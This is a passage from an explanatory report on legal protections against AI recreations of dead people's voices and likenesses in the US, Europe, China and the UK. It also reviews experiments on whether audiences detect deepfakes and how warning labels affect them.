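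The bill would make it unlawful to publish or distribute a replica without the rights holder's authorisation if the person or company responsible knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. An individual would owe $5,000 for each work and a company $25,000, or the actual damages and profits if these were higher. A website that ignored its duties under the bill could owe up to $750,000. A widow who chats in private with a simulation of her husband would not be liable, because she makes nothing available to the public. A company could be liable if it designed or marketed its service mainly to replicate particular people without authorisation.

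Like California's law, the bill exempts documentaries and historical or biographical works unless they create a false impression of authenticity. Under the bill, however, it would not matter whether the film-maker intended to mislead anyone. The three laws therefore treat the same undisclosed voice clone differently. The table shows how they apply to a performer who lived in New York and whose heirs have registered their claim in both states.

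| A documentary uses a dead performer's cloned voice without consent | California | New York | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers understand that the voice is synthetic | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Viewers take it for a real recording, as the director intended | Heirs can sue | Exempt | Heirs can sue |
| Viewers take it for a real recording, though the director did not intend it | Exempt | Exempt | Heirs can sue |

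The bill's documentary exemption would not cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, except where the First Amendment protects the use. Filmmakers could therefore need consent to use a replica of a dead singer's voice on a biographical film's soundtrack, even if they told viewers it was a replica.

The bill expressly bars defendants from avoiding liability by having told the public that a replica was unauthorised or made by AI. This is the opposite of New York's original approach, and it fits the nature of the right, since a label is not the owner's permission. A label would still help documentary-makers stay within the exemption, by preventing the false impression that takes a film outside it. It would not help an advertiser selling tea in this way, because no exemption covers its commercial.

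State laws would still differ if the bill passed. It would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works but preserve those that existed on 2 January 2025. California had enacted AB 1836 by then, but New York had only its original section 50-f, so a studio could argue that federal law displaced the wider claims New York added in December 2025. Heirs would reply that the section itself is older than the cut-off date. A court would have to settle the point unless Congress clarified it.

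### The free-speech dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress* (2026), it called the proposal a broad property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style" and argued that it would add another layer of internet censorship to existing takedown systems. The complaint about style goes too far, because the bill covers only highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. A song in the style of Prince, sung by someone else in their own voice, would not be covered.

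The complaint about takedowns is stronger. Once a rights holder sent a valid notice, a video site would have to remove the material as soon as practicable to keep its protection from liability. Suppose a dead politician's family objected to a critical documentary that used a clearly labelled voice clone. The film-maker could send a counter-notice, but only with a signature witnessed in person by a notary, a sworn statement and agreement to a court's jurisdiction. After at least 14 days, the site could restore the film but would not have to. If the family went to court, the film would come down again. If the documentary was released before an election, the delay could matter more than the verdict. An anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity to contest a takedown.

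The sponsors answer that the bill excludes uses the First Amendment protects. They also added the counter-notice procedure, which *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents as a safeguard for free speech. The bill would impose a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, including one sent without considering the exemptions in good faith. That should deter an heir who knows that a film is exempt, but it does less to deter one who sincerely believes that viewers were misled, which is a likely source of disputes over documentaries.

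EFF also thinks the bill could harm performers because its restrictions on licensing a voice or likeness to a studio or record label are too weak, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. The ten-year limit partly addresses this concern for living performers, but it does not apply to licences that heirs grant after a death, so an heir could sign away control for the whole remaining term.

Complete Music Update reported that three Republicans raised free-speech concerns at the June committee meeting, including Ted Cruz, who questioned whether the federal bill protected parody well enough. The bill's exemption covers satire and parody that are "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", while California's exemption has neither condition. Cruz's concern has some basis in the text, because a comedian sued under the federal bill might have to defend the public value of a joke.

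Cruz let the bill out of committee but stopped it on the Senate floor. On 30 September Blackburn asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a formal vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, asking whether the bill could reach AI images like those President Trump posts, or satire from sites like *The Onion*. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, said that he offered to work with Blackburn on the text. Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech and called it a tool against online scams, while Coons said it had been through every stage a bill normally needs. Cruz and Blackburn, both Republicans, had also fallen out over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and talks on a larger package that would have included the bill had failed.

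## How do other countries protect the dead?

American statutes treat a dead performer's voice as property that heirs can license or sell. Other countries mostly take different approaches. German courts protect the dead person's dignity, and Chinese law lets close relatives sue. The United Kingdom has no general right in a person's likeness, even for the living. Denmark's government wants to amend its copyright act to protect against digital imitations.

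### Data protection law stops at death

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see, correct and erase the data that companies hold about them, including voice recordings and messages. Recital 27 of its preamble excludes the dead but lets member states make their own rules. The exclusion fits the regulation's dependence on a person who can consent, object or ask for erasure, because after a death nobody can do so unless national law names someone. The British version has the same limit, according to Appleyard Lees' *Could the UK follow Denmark’s proposal to regulate AI-generated deepfakes*. Friends whose messages are in a dead person's archive keep their own rights against a company that processes it.

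Since 2016, French law has let people leave instructions on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their data after death, and name someone to carry them out (Article 85 of the data protection act). An instruction to a particular company requires specific consent, so a clause in the general terms of use is not enough. Without instructions, heirs can close accounts, obtain what they need to settle the estate and receive data that resembles family mementos. An order to erase someone's messages would leave little material for a chatbot, but it would do much less to prevent a voice clone made from their broadcast interviews.

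Danish law extends the GDPR's protection for ten years after death. Italian law lets relatives exercise a dead person's data rights for family reasons, unless that person prohibited this in writing. But these rights offer weak protection against AI recreations. The law firm Macfarlanes concludes in *Protect yourself at all times* that data protection law gives even living people no clear-cut way to stop a digital replica.

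France also has a criminal offence that is more directly relevant to recreations. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), it covers sharing AI-made images or speech of a person without consent, unless it is obvious or stated that the material is artificial. Labelling a recreation as AI-made can therefore avoid the offence even without consent. It is uncertain whether the offence protects people who died before the recreation was made.

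### Dignity and money in Germany

Klaus Mann published his novel *Mephisto* in Amsterdam in 1936, while in exile from Nazi Germany. Its main character is an actor who gives up his convictions for a career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, Mann's former brother-in-law, who was famous for playing Mephistopheles in Goethe's *Faust* and had risen under Hermann Göring's patronage. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition. He lost at first, but a Hamburg appeal court banned the book, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1968.

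The publisher then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the ban violated artistic freedom. In 1971 the judges held that the right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can have it. The judges also held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues, since respect for dignity would mean little if anyone could degrade a person as soon as they died. They split three to three on whether this justified the ban, so the complaint failed.

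Germany's *Mephisto* decision protects dead people against gross distortion of the lives they led. This protection weakens as memory of the person fades, whereas on Pitcher's account the claim of the person who once lived does not weaken. Another publisher released the banned novel in 1981, and nobody went to court to stop it. In its 2007 *Esra* decision, the Constitutional Court told judges to presume that a novel is fiction, which makes a similar ban less likely today. A documentary-maker who uses a cloned voice to speak invented words could hardly rely on that presumption.

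The *Mephisto* ruling gave little protection against people who used the dead in flattering ways for profit. After Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her let a car manufacturer sell a "Marlene" model and a cosmetics company advertise a "Marlene-Look" with her portrait. In December 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice awarded compensation for such uses for the first time (Griese, 2000, *Federal Supreme Court Increases Protection of Posthumous Personality Rights in Advertising*). In the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999), the court held that the right of personality protects commercial as well as non-material interests. The commercial part passes to the heirs, who must exercise it in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes.

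This condition is close to the ethical test for proxy consent. In the hologram example, a German court, unlike a Californian one, could let the singer's letter override the wishes of the two children who wanted the tour.

A companion case concerned a Toshiba advertisement that evoked Dietrich's film *The Blue Angel* with a similarly dressed person and a play on the "Blue Angel" environmental label, according to the legal newsletter IRIS. The lower courts refused her daughter, Maria Riva, a licence fee, but the Federal Court of Justice found for her. A Constitutional Court ruling ended Riva's 13-year legal dispute with the company, the broadcaster DW reported. The case is a useful precedent against voice clones because Toshiba used a stand-in, and a clone also imitates a person without replaying a recording.

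In Germany, the commercial right lasts ten years after death. The Federal Court of Justice set this limit in 2006 in a case brought by the heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski, who died in 1991. They tried to stop exhibition organisers from using his name as a web address, and the court rejected their claim (Krohn, 2007, *Domains Named After Deceased Famous People*). German law already gave relatives control over the publication of a dead person's picture for the same period. Protection of dignity can last longer, but relatives who rely on it can normally obtain only an order to stop the use, not compensation.

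### Denmark's copyright plan

Denmark's government notified the European Commission of a draft law in 2025. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave the law's starting date as 31 March 2026. The government later moved the date to 1 July, but the law did not take effect then either. In October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, announced a new bill that she hoped would take effect at the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). Parliament still had to approve it (The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026).

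The 2025 draft contained two rights, whose details the new bill may change. One would protect everybody by requiring consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, including appearance and voice, according to Mondaq's *Proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics*. The other would protect performers against imitations of their performances, but only if they are citizens or residents of the European Economic Area, according to Teilmann-Lock.

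Both rights would last for 50 years after the year of the person's death, whereas Danish performers' existing rights run from the performance or its release. According to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, the drafters counted from death partly because they considered unauthorised deepfakes of performers particularly offensive and partly because the term is easier to calculate. A schoolteacher's family would have the same 50 years of protection as a film star's, without the renewals that the American NO FAKES bill would require.

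Denmark's draft requires the consent of the person imitated, which a dead person cannot give. For performers, it applies the inheritance rule in the country's copyright act, according to the text in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). That rule passes a performer's right to their heirs but lets people leave binding instructions in a will, so a Danish performer could forbid recreations much as Robin Williams did. For people who weren't performers, the heirs would presumably decide.

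The Danish draft requires no consent for caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. This list, which the IP Helpdesk gives for the right covering everybody, does not include documentaries or biographies. A Danish director might therefore need the heirs' consent for a clearly labelled voice clone that a Californian director could use without it.

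The rights would apply only to publication. A widower could still animate his wife's photograph at home, and the rights would not cover a chatbot that only writes text, because it imitates no physical characteristic. Families would enforce the rights mainly through the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets the rules for reporting illegal content to platforms. The European Parliament's research service describes the draft as an attempt to give such reports a firm legal basis (EPRS, 2026).

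### Close relatives in China

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets the spouse, children and parents of a dead person sue anyone who infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If the person left no spouse or children and the parents have died, other close relatives, such as siblings or grandchildren, can sue. Cheng (2025), who examined the private law of "AI resurrection", finds that the Code gives relatives a remedy when someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent.

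This article covers claimants such as the parents of Qiao Renliang, who objected to the avatar that fans made of their son. It sets no fixed term, so protection lasts as long as a close relative is alive to sue. It also doesn't require most of the family to support a claim. One daughter could presumably challenge a recreation that her brothers had ordered, though a court might give weight to evidence that the dead parent had agreed to it.

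Article 994 does not mention the voice, but another article of the Code applies the rules on likeness to voices by analogy. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin, a living voice artist whose recordings companies had used to make a text-to-speech product. A summary from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2025), classes it as a case about the right to one's voice. The court held that this right extends to an AI voice that listeners can recognise as the artist's, and that owning copyright in her recordings did not entitle a company to clone her voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan. A family suing over a clone of a dead singer's voice would have to persuade a court to combine this reasoning with Article 994.

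Relatives in China can also access, copy, correct and delete a dead person's personal data if they have a legitimate interest, unless the person arranged otherwise before dying, China Daily reported. A son could therefore ask a chatbot company to delete his father's messages, even if his sister had uploaded them.

Chinese regulators have begun to add rules for the companies themselves, a move that Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* (2026) linked to the growing trade in avatars of the dead. Draft rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, target unauthorised use of personal data and digital impersonation, according to LatestLY's *How China's Super Brain creates AI clones of the deceased*. Such rules could matter most for people whose relatives are dead or are themselves the customers.

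### The British campaign

According to the law firm CMS, a British government report of March 2026 confirmed that the country has no general image or personality right. When the Dietrich judgment came out, Osborne Clarke's *Marlene Dietrich's daughter recovers damages for Toshiba ad use* warned British advertisers that Germany was different because no personality right survived death in Britain. That is still true, and English law does not recognise libel of the dead either.

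In the UK, an estate has to rely on laws made for other purposes. Passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about the source or endorsement of a product, may help an estate that still runs a business around the dead person's name. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also forbids naming someone as the author of a work they did not create, and this protection lasts for 20 years after death. Copyright in recordings may be more useful, but it often belongs to someone other than the estate. John Enser, a media lawyer at CMS, said that a deepfake made from an actor's voice probably infringes someone's rights, perhaps a film studio's, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

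Pressure for a new right grew in the UK during 2026. A House of Lords committee recommended statutory protection against unauthorised digital replicas, the law firm Ashfords reported in *AI, copyright and digital replicas*. In September the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill to require companies to get explicit consent before modelling someone's behaviour or personality. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support, according to Howse (2026) in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*. The performers' union Equity (2026) called for personality rights later that month.

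On 30 November the union published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 people had signed it, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet. The union wants the right to cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers could license these attributes for agreed uses and periods, and anyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. The government has promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year.

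These proposals mainly address harms to living people, such as lost work and sexual deepfakes. A right to object would not protect the dead unless Parliament also decided who could object on their behalf and for how long. Making it a property right for performers would bring it closer to the American approach.

### One singer under seven laws

Suppose a popular singer, a German citizen who never lived in the United States, died in 1996 and left one daughter. In December 2026, a company clones her voice from old records and releases a new love song under her name. The company asks nobody for permission and does not mention AI. The daughter sues wherever the song is on sale, and each court applies its own law.

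| Where she sues | Protection 30 years after the death | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California | A property right that lasts 70 years, if the voice had commercial value | She can claim at least $10,000, provided she registered first |
| New York | None, because her mother did not live there | No claim under the statute |
| Germany | The commercial right ended in 2006, but some protection of dignity may remain | No licence fee, and probably no order to stop a harmless song |
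| France | Her mother's own privacy and image rights ended at death | She would have to show harm to herself, or a court would have to apply the deepfake offence to the dead |
| Denmark, on the terms of the 2025 draft | Until the end of 2046 | She can demand removal of the song |
| China | For as long as close relatives survive | She can sue if the court protects the voice like a likeness |
| United Kingdom | No general right, and the protection against false attribution ended in 2016 | No claim, unless an estate business can show passing off |

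A prominent notice that the voice was synthetic would take the song outside the French offence and weaken a British passing-off claim, but it would not replace the consent that Californian law and the Danish draft require. The EU's separate labelling duty would not give the daughter a veto.

If the company used the voice for a racist marching song, the German case would change most. The daughter could argue that the song grossly distorted her mother's life, and she would have a fair chance of getting an order to stop it, though her claim would be weaker because memory of her mother had faded over thirty years. In California the content would matter less, because the company needed permission for either song.

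The record company that owns the old recordings might have its own copyright claim if the cloner copied them, but the company could also be the one making the clone. Under the Beijing court's reasoning, owning the recordings would not give it permission to copy the voice. In Britain, unless the singer's contract said otherwise, the daughter would probably have no way to object.

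## Do audiences notice recreations, and do labels help them?

California's exemption for documentaries depends on whether viewers take a recreation for an authentic recording, and the French offence does not apply where the artificial origin is obvious. Applying either rule requires some idea of what an audience will notice. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this mainly with the voices and faces of living or invented people, so their results need some adjustment to apply to recreations of the dead.

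### How often people notice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant method, using each person's recorded answers to two prompts. In the first of two listening tests, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11% for genuine clips of two people with similar voices. An audience faces almost the same task when a documentary plays an old interview and then has a clone read the subject's letters.

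In the other test, 300 listeners knew to look out for fakes. They heard one clip at a time and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine voices, where guessing would score 50%. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted ones. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the two effects. Reading a letter aloud is scripted speech, which seems to be harder to judge, though a film usually gives its audience more than five seconds to listen.

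Listeners in earlier experiments with weaker clones were 70% to 80% accurate, according to Barrington and colleagues' review. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that artificial voices did not sound more human than recordings of people, although some artificial faces do look more human than real ones. Cloning software has since improved, so listeners would probably do worse today than in any of these studies.

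Knowing a person's face may not help viewers spot an AI-generated picture of them. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a photograph of each of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They then showed 115 viewers a mixture of real and artificial pictures, each with the celebrity's name. The viewers judged the pictures correctly 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and caught about a third of the artificial ones.

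Familiarity with a face helped viewers judge real photographs but not artificial ones. Kramer and colleagues estimated that viewers who knew a face extremely well would accept 79% of its real photographs, compared with 59% for viewers who didn't know it at all. The viewers who knew the face best did slightly worse with artificial pictures, identifying 29% as artificial, compared with 34% for those who didn't know it. They may have recognised the person and taken that as a sign that the picture was real.

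Viewers did better when they had real photographs for comparison. Kramer and colleagues showed 127 other people the same pictures, each between two photographs labelled as real, and the share of artificial pictures they caught rose to 56%. Without the labels, another 120 people picked out the artificial picture in only 33% of the sets that contained one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. Viewers can find plenty of authenticated photographs of Robin Williams to check a doubtful picture against, but they usually can't do this for a picture of somebody's grandfather.

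With video, viewers can also judge movement. For *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of AI-made videos of people, researchers showed viewers pairs of clips and asked which might be fake, allowing "both" and "neither" as answers. When one clip was AI-made and the other genuine, viewers flagged the AI-made clip 40.2% of the time, but chose it as the more realistic of the two only 23.8% of the time. Many apparently preferred the look of the genuine footage without concluding that the other clip was fake. A cinema audience has no genuine version to compare with the recreation.

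Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared videos made by animating still photographs, by widening real footage to generate what lay outside the frame, and by generating whole scenes from a written description. The first two methods resemble what documentary-makers do with archives. Eighty-seven people with no professional experience of AI or video judged 36 silent clips, half of them genuine, and scored 60% overall. They did worst on widened footage of historical scenes, which they detected only 32% of the time.

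The table sets these results side by side. In every row, the viewers or listeners knew that some of the material was artificial.

| What people judged | Artificial items they caught | Genuine items they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 67% |
| Pictures of celebrities (Kramer and colleagues) | 32% | 70% |
| The same pictures beside two labelled photographs | 56% | 62% |
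| Animated photographs (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |
| Widened footage | 49% | 64% |
| Video from a written description | 43% | 64% |

The 79% for animated photographs may not mean that viewers would notice talking portraits of the dead as often. Sarfraz and colleagues used different software for each method. The scenes from written descriptions came from Google's Veo 3, a leading system in 2025, and the animated photographs came from a smaller model, so viewers may have been noticing the weaker software. The clips were also silent, so viewers couldn't check whether a mouth matched its words.

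The right-hand column matters to honest film-makers because viewers on the alert for AI rejected about a third of the genuine voices and videos, and mistook more than half of the genuine nature scenes for AI.

Viewers are not normally asked to look for fakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes an experiment that began under the same condition. Some participants watched a set of videos that included a high-quality deepfake with neutral content, and others watched only authentic videos. The deepfake made no detectable difference, as 32.9% of the first group and 34.1% of the second reported something out of the ordinary. According to Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, only 21.6% of participants could then pick the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. These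 results suggest that most viewers would accept a competent recreation shown without a notice.

### What stays with viewers afterwards

Legal scholars and psychologists worried early on that such clips would plant false memories more effectively than older kinds of misinformation. Murphy, Ching and colleagues tested this in *Face/Off* (2023) by telling 436 people about six film remakes, four real and two invented, such as a version of *The Shining* starring Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Three came with a short clip and the others with only a sentence or two of description. On average, 49% of participants reported a memory of the invented films, and many remembered a fake remake as better than the original.

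The 49% is less alarming than it sounds because Murphy and colleagues counted anyone who said they had heard of the film, even if they hadn't seen any of it, and participants had just read a description. More importantly, the clips misled participants no more than the text did. A false caption might mislead viewers about a dead person's life as much as a false voice would.

However, some evidence suggests that seeing a fake video can mislead people more than hearing about it. In a 2010 experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, people who watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task were three times as likely to sign a witness statement as people who were only told that the video existed. Perhaps video has a stronger effect when people believe they were present at the event. Most documentary viewers were not present at the events shown, but a dead person's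 relatives and colleagues may have been, and they could confuse a recreated scene with their own memories.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky describe three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, on what happens when viewers know that a video is fake. In the first two, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, an invented local official, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group watched a version of Carter's video in which noise covered the incriminating words.

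The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason.

| Deepfake shown | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, first experiment | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Official, second experiment | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Influencer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

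A specific warning thus removed much of the clip's influence, but about half of the viewers still relied on it. Disbelief in the warning does not explain this, because Clark and Lewandowsky found that between 45% and 54% of the warned participants who said they thought the video was a deepfake still used its content to find the person guilty.

John Carter was invented for the experiment, a weakness in the result that Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Film audiences readily judge characters guilty while knowing they are fictional, and some participants may have done the same, treating the confession as part of the plot. Fewer people might condemn a real man on the basis of a clip they knew to be fake. On the other hand, the warning had a screen to itself, while viewers at home can miss a label altogether.

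Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in two larger experiments of 1,250 people each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run and then watched a deepfake of a witness on a podcast naming a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their belief in his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than a control group did after reading the same briefing without seeing the video. Spearing and colleagues then added a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and voiceover cut the video's effect by only about half.

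They suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. After a warning discredits the witness, the fake accusation is still the only available explanation of who was driving. Biographies have many such gaps. Suppose nobody knows why a singer left her band, and a film fills the gap with her cloned voice blaming the drummer. Viewers may read the label and accept that the voice is artificial, but still think the drummer was probably to blame.

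### Wording and timing

The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment asked people to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It did not make them more likely to think the clip they watched was fake, but it did make them less willing to believe what the clip showed, even when it was genuine. Among people who watched the real actor speak the lines, the average rating of Carter's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they create doubt without identifying which videos to doubt.

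The warning about the particular video was far better at persuading people that the clip was a deepfake. The two wordings had similar effects on judgments of guilt, but each group had 40 or fewer people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

A film that opens with "some voices in this programme were made with AI" leaves viewers to guess which ones. Listeners in the same position in Barrington and colleagues' study misjudged a third of the genuine voices. A notice on the artificial passage itself avoids this problem.

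The warnings in these experiments also implied deception. "Deepfake" suggests trickery, and Spearing and colleagues told participants that the content was "likely to be false". A family that has approved a clone to read a real letter would want to say only that the voice is artificial. Even milder wording may make viewers doubt the letter. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which labels saying that online content was AI-generated made people believe it less, but barely changed how likely they were to engage with it. That would be a problem for a genuine letter, because viewers should still believe its words even though the voice is artificial. A label such as "her own letter, read by an AI copy of her voice" might make that distinction clear, but none of these experiments tested one like it.

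In both sets of experiments, the warning came before the video and participants answered questions within minutes, conditions that favour the label. Spearing and colleagues kept the warning on screen for at least five seconds, and they point out that real labels are often subtle and go unnoticed. The results also don't show whether people remember a label a month later, when they may recall the clone's words without it.

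There is some indirect evidence that disclosing a recreation twice may help. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier study of a misleading article written by AI. Warning readers beforehand that AI systems make errors did not reduce the article's influence, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. The study used text and a correction that addressed its actual errors, so the result does not apply directly to a voice in a film. It gives some support to placing a notice at the recreated passage and an explanation at the end. If the only notice is in the closing credits, viewers see it after they have taken in the scene, and it usually doesn't identify which parts they should reconsider.

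### Whether a label is believed, and what it does to everything else

Between 60% and 82% of the people who read Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Most of them explained this by pointing to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. They had apparently been checking the label against what they saw. As deepfake software improves, viewers who find no flaws may decide that the label is wrong.

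*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* similarly concludes that warnings do not help viewers see the irregularities in a deepfake for themselves. Accepting a warning therefore means trusting whoever issued it, and viewers may dismiss one that seems politically motivated. Film-makers are more likely to be believed than social media platforms, because viewers have little reason to doubt a director who admits that a voice in her own film is artificial.

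False labels also influence viewers. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the genuine video of Carter was a deepfake, the average participant leaned towards believing them, and the share who judged him guilty from the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Dishonest people caught on tape can therefore benefit by claiming that the tape is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". After a death, heirs or relatives embarrassed by a genuine recording could call it a clone, and the only person certain of having said the words could not contradict them.

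It is less clear whether an accurate label reduces trust in the genuine material around it. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who had read the warning also had less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the voiceover was part of the labelled video and was also made with an AI voice generator. The finding suggests that a warning attached to a whole film will affect how much viewers trust its narrator.

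The opposite worry is that labelling some items makes the rest look authentic, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues report that earlier research found this effect with misleading content, while other studies of AI warnings found a loss of trust in both true and false material. Their participants saw only one video, so they could not test for the implied truth effect. Both effects could occur, depending on how consistent the labelling seems. If a documentary labels its first three cloned passages but not the fourth, viewers have good reason to think the fourth is an old recording, so a film-maker who labels any cloned passage should label them all.

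### From living strangers to the dead

Fabrications about the dead might do more lasting damage than those about living politicians, because the dead can't deny them. The experiments provide indirect evidence on this, since John Carter never denied the bribe and the politician in the hit-and-run story never replied to the witness. Half of the warned viewers relied on the confession when the accused man was as silent as a dead one. An experiment would need to include a denial to measure how much one helps.

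Research on real politicians is more mixed. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports that fact-checks made people less likely to believe a fabricated video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the ill feeling faded within a week. But politicians stay in the news and make new impressions, while a recreation may be the last public impression people get of a dead schoolteacher.

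How much viewers already know about the person makes a large difference. Nobody in these experiments had a previous opinion of John Carter. Spearing and colleagues think warnings may work better when a deepfake clearly contradicts what a well-known person said or did. If so, warnings would protect Elizabeth II far more than the murdered Tanzanian woman whose recreation cautioned others about travelling alone. The experimental results therefore apply best to obscure dead people, whom viewers know only through the recreation.

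Viewers may also be poor judges of speech from another place or time. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, British participants thought the witness less likely to be a deepfake when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, and they found her accusation more reliable. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that listeners notice an artificial voice more easily in a familiar accent. If they are right, most audiences will have trouble detecting a cloned voice of someone who grew up in the 1890s.

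Audiences can sometimes spot a recreation because it mentions something from after the person's death. Anyone who knows that a singer died in 1996 will suspect a song about smartphones in her voice, but the date of her death gives them no reason to doubt a recreation of her reading her 1985 diary.

These experiments also measured belief in false content, which many recreations don't contain. If a cloned voice reads a real letter, viewers who forget the label still have a true belief about what the person wrote, and are wrong only in thinking they heard her. If the words are invented, viewers who disregard the label, perhaps half the audience, are left with a false belief about the person herself. A clip's lasting influence is therefore a much stronger objection to inventing words than to cloning a voice to read real ones.

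In one American court case, everyone knew they were watching a recreation. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, and in 2025 his family showed an AI video of him at the sentencing of his killer, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas. The figure began by saying it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). It then told the court that Pelkey believed in forgiveness and that in another life he and Horcasitas "probably could have been friends". The judge, Todd Lang, replied, "I love that AI", and called the forgiveness genuine, as ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reported.

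The label was very clear, but the judge still took the video as showing what Pelkey would have felt. He had some other grounds for this, since ten people had spoken in support of Pelkey before the video played, and he said the forgiveness matched the character he had heard about. The message doesn't seem to have won Horcasitas any leniency, as his sentence was a year longer than prosecutors had asked for. Still, the case suggests that people may accept the words as a dead man's own even when a notice has told them that he didn't speak them.

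### What the public finds acceptable

Surveys about recreating the dead have mostly asked about permission. In August 2023, researchers asked 222 American adults about an invented case. Catherine, a woman in her twenties, dies in a car crash, and her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, recordings and pictures she left. When her wishes were unknown, 11% of respondents thought this was socially acceptable. The figure rose to 27% when they learned that her parents had agreed.

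The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the respondents that Catherine had agreed to the idea while she was alive, and told the other half that she had objected. The recreation was acceptable to 58% of the first group and 3% of the second. Because the groups were random, what they heard about her wishes almost certainly caused the gap. The rise from 11% to 27% is weaker evidence that parental consent matters, since everyone answered those two questions in the same order and may have felt that the new detail called for a different answer.

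When asked to imagine being Catherine, 59% of respondents would not have agreed to the recreation and 28% would have. When asked to imagine being her parents, only 17% would have agreed. The researchers tentatively concluded that the law should forbid recreations unless the person had consented. But the sample was small, and the story involved friends, a young woman and a sudden death. People might answer differently about a grandmother who has told her family she wants her great-grandchildren to hear her.

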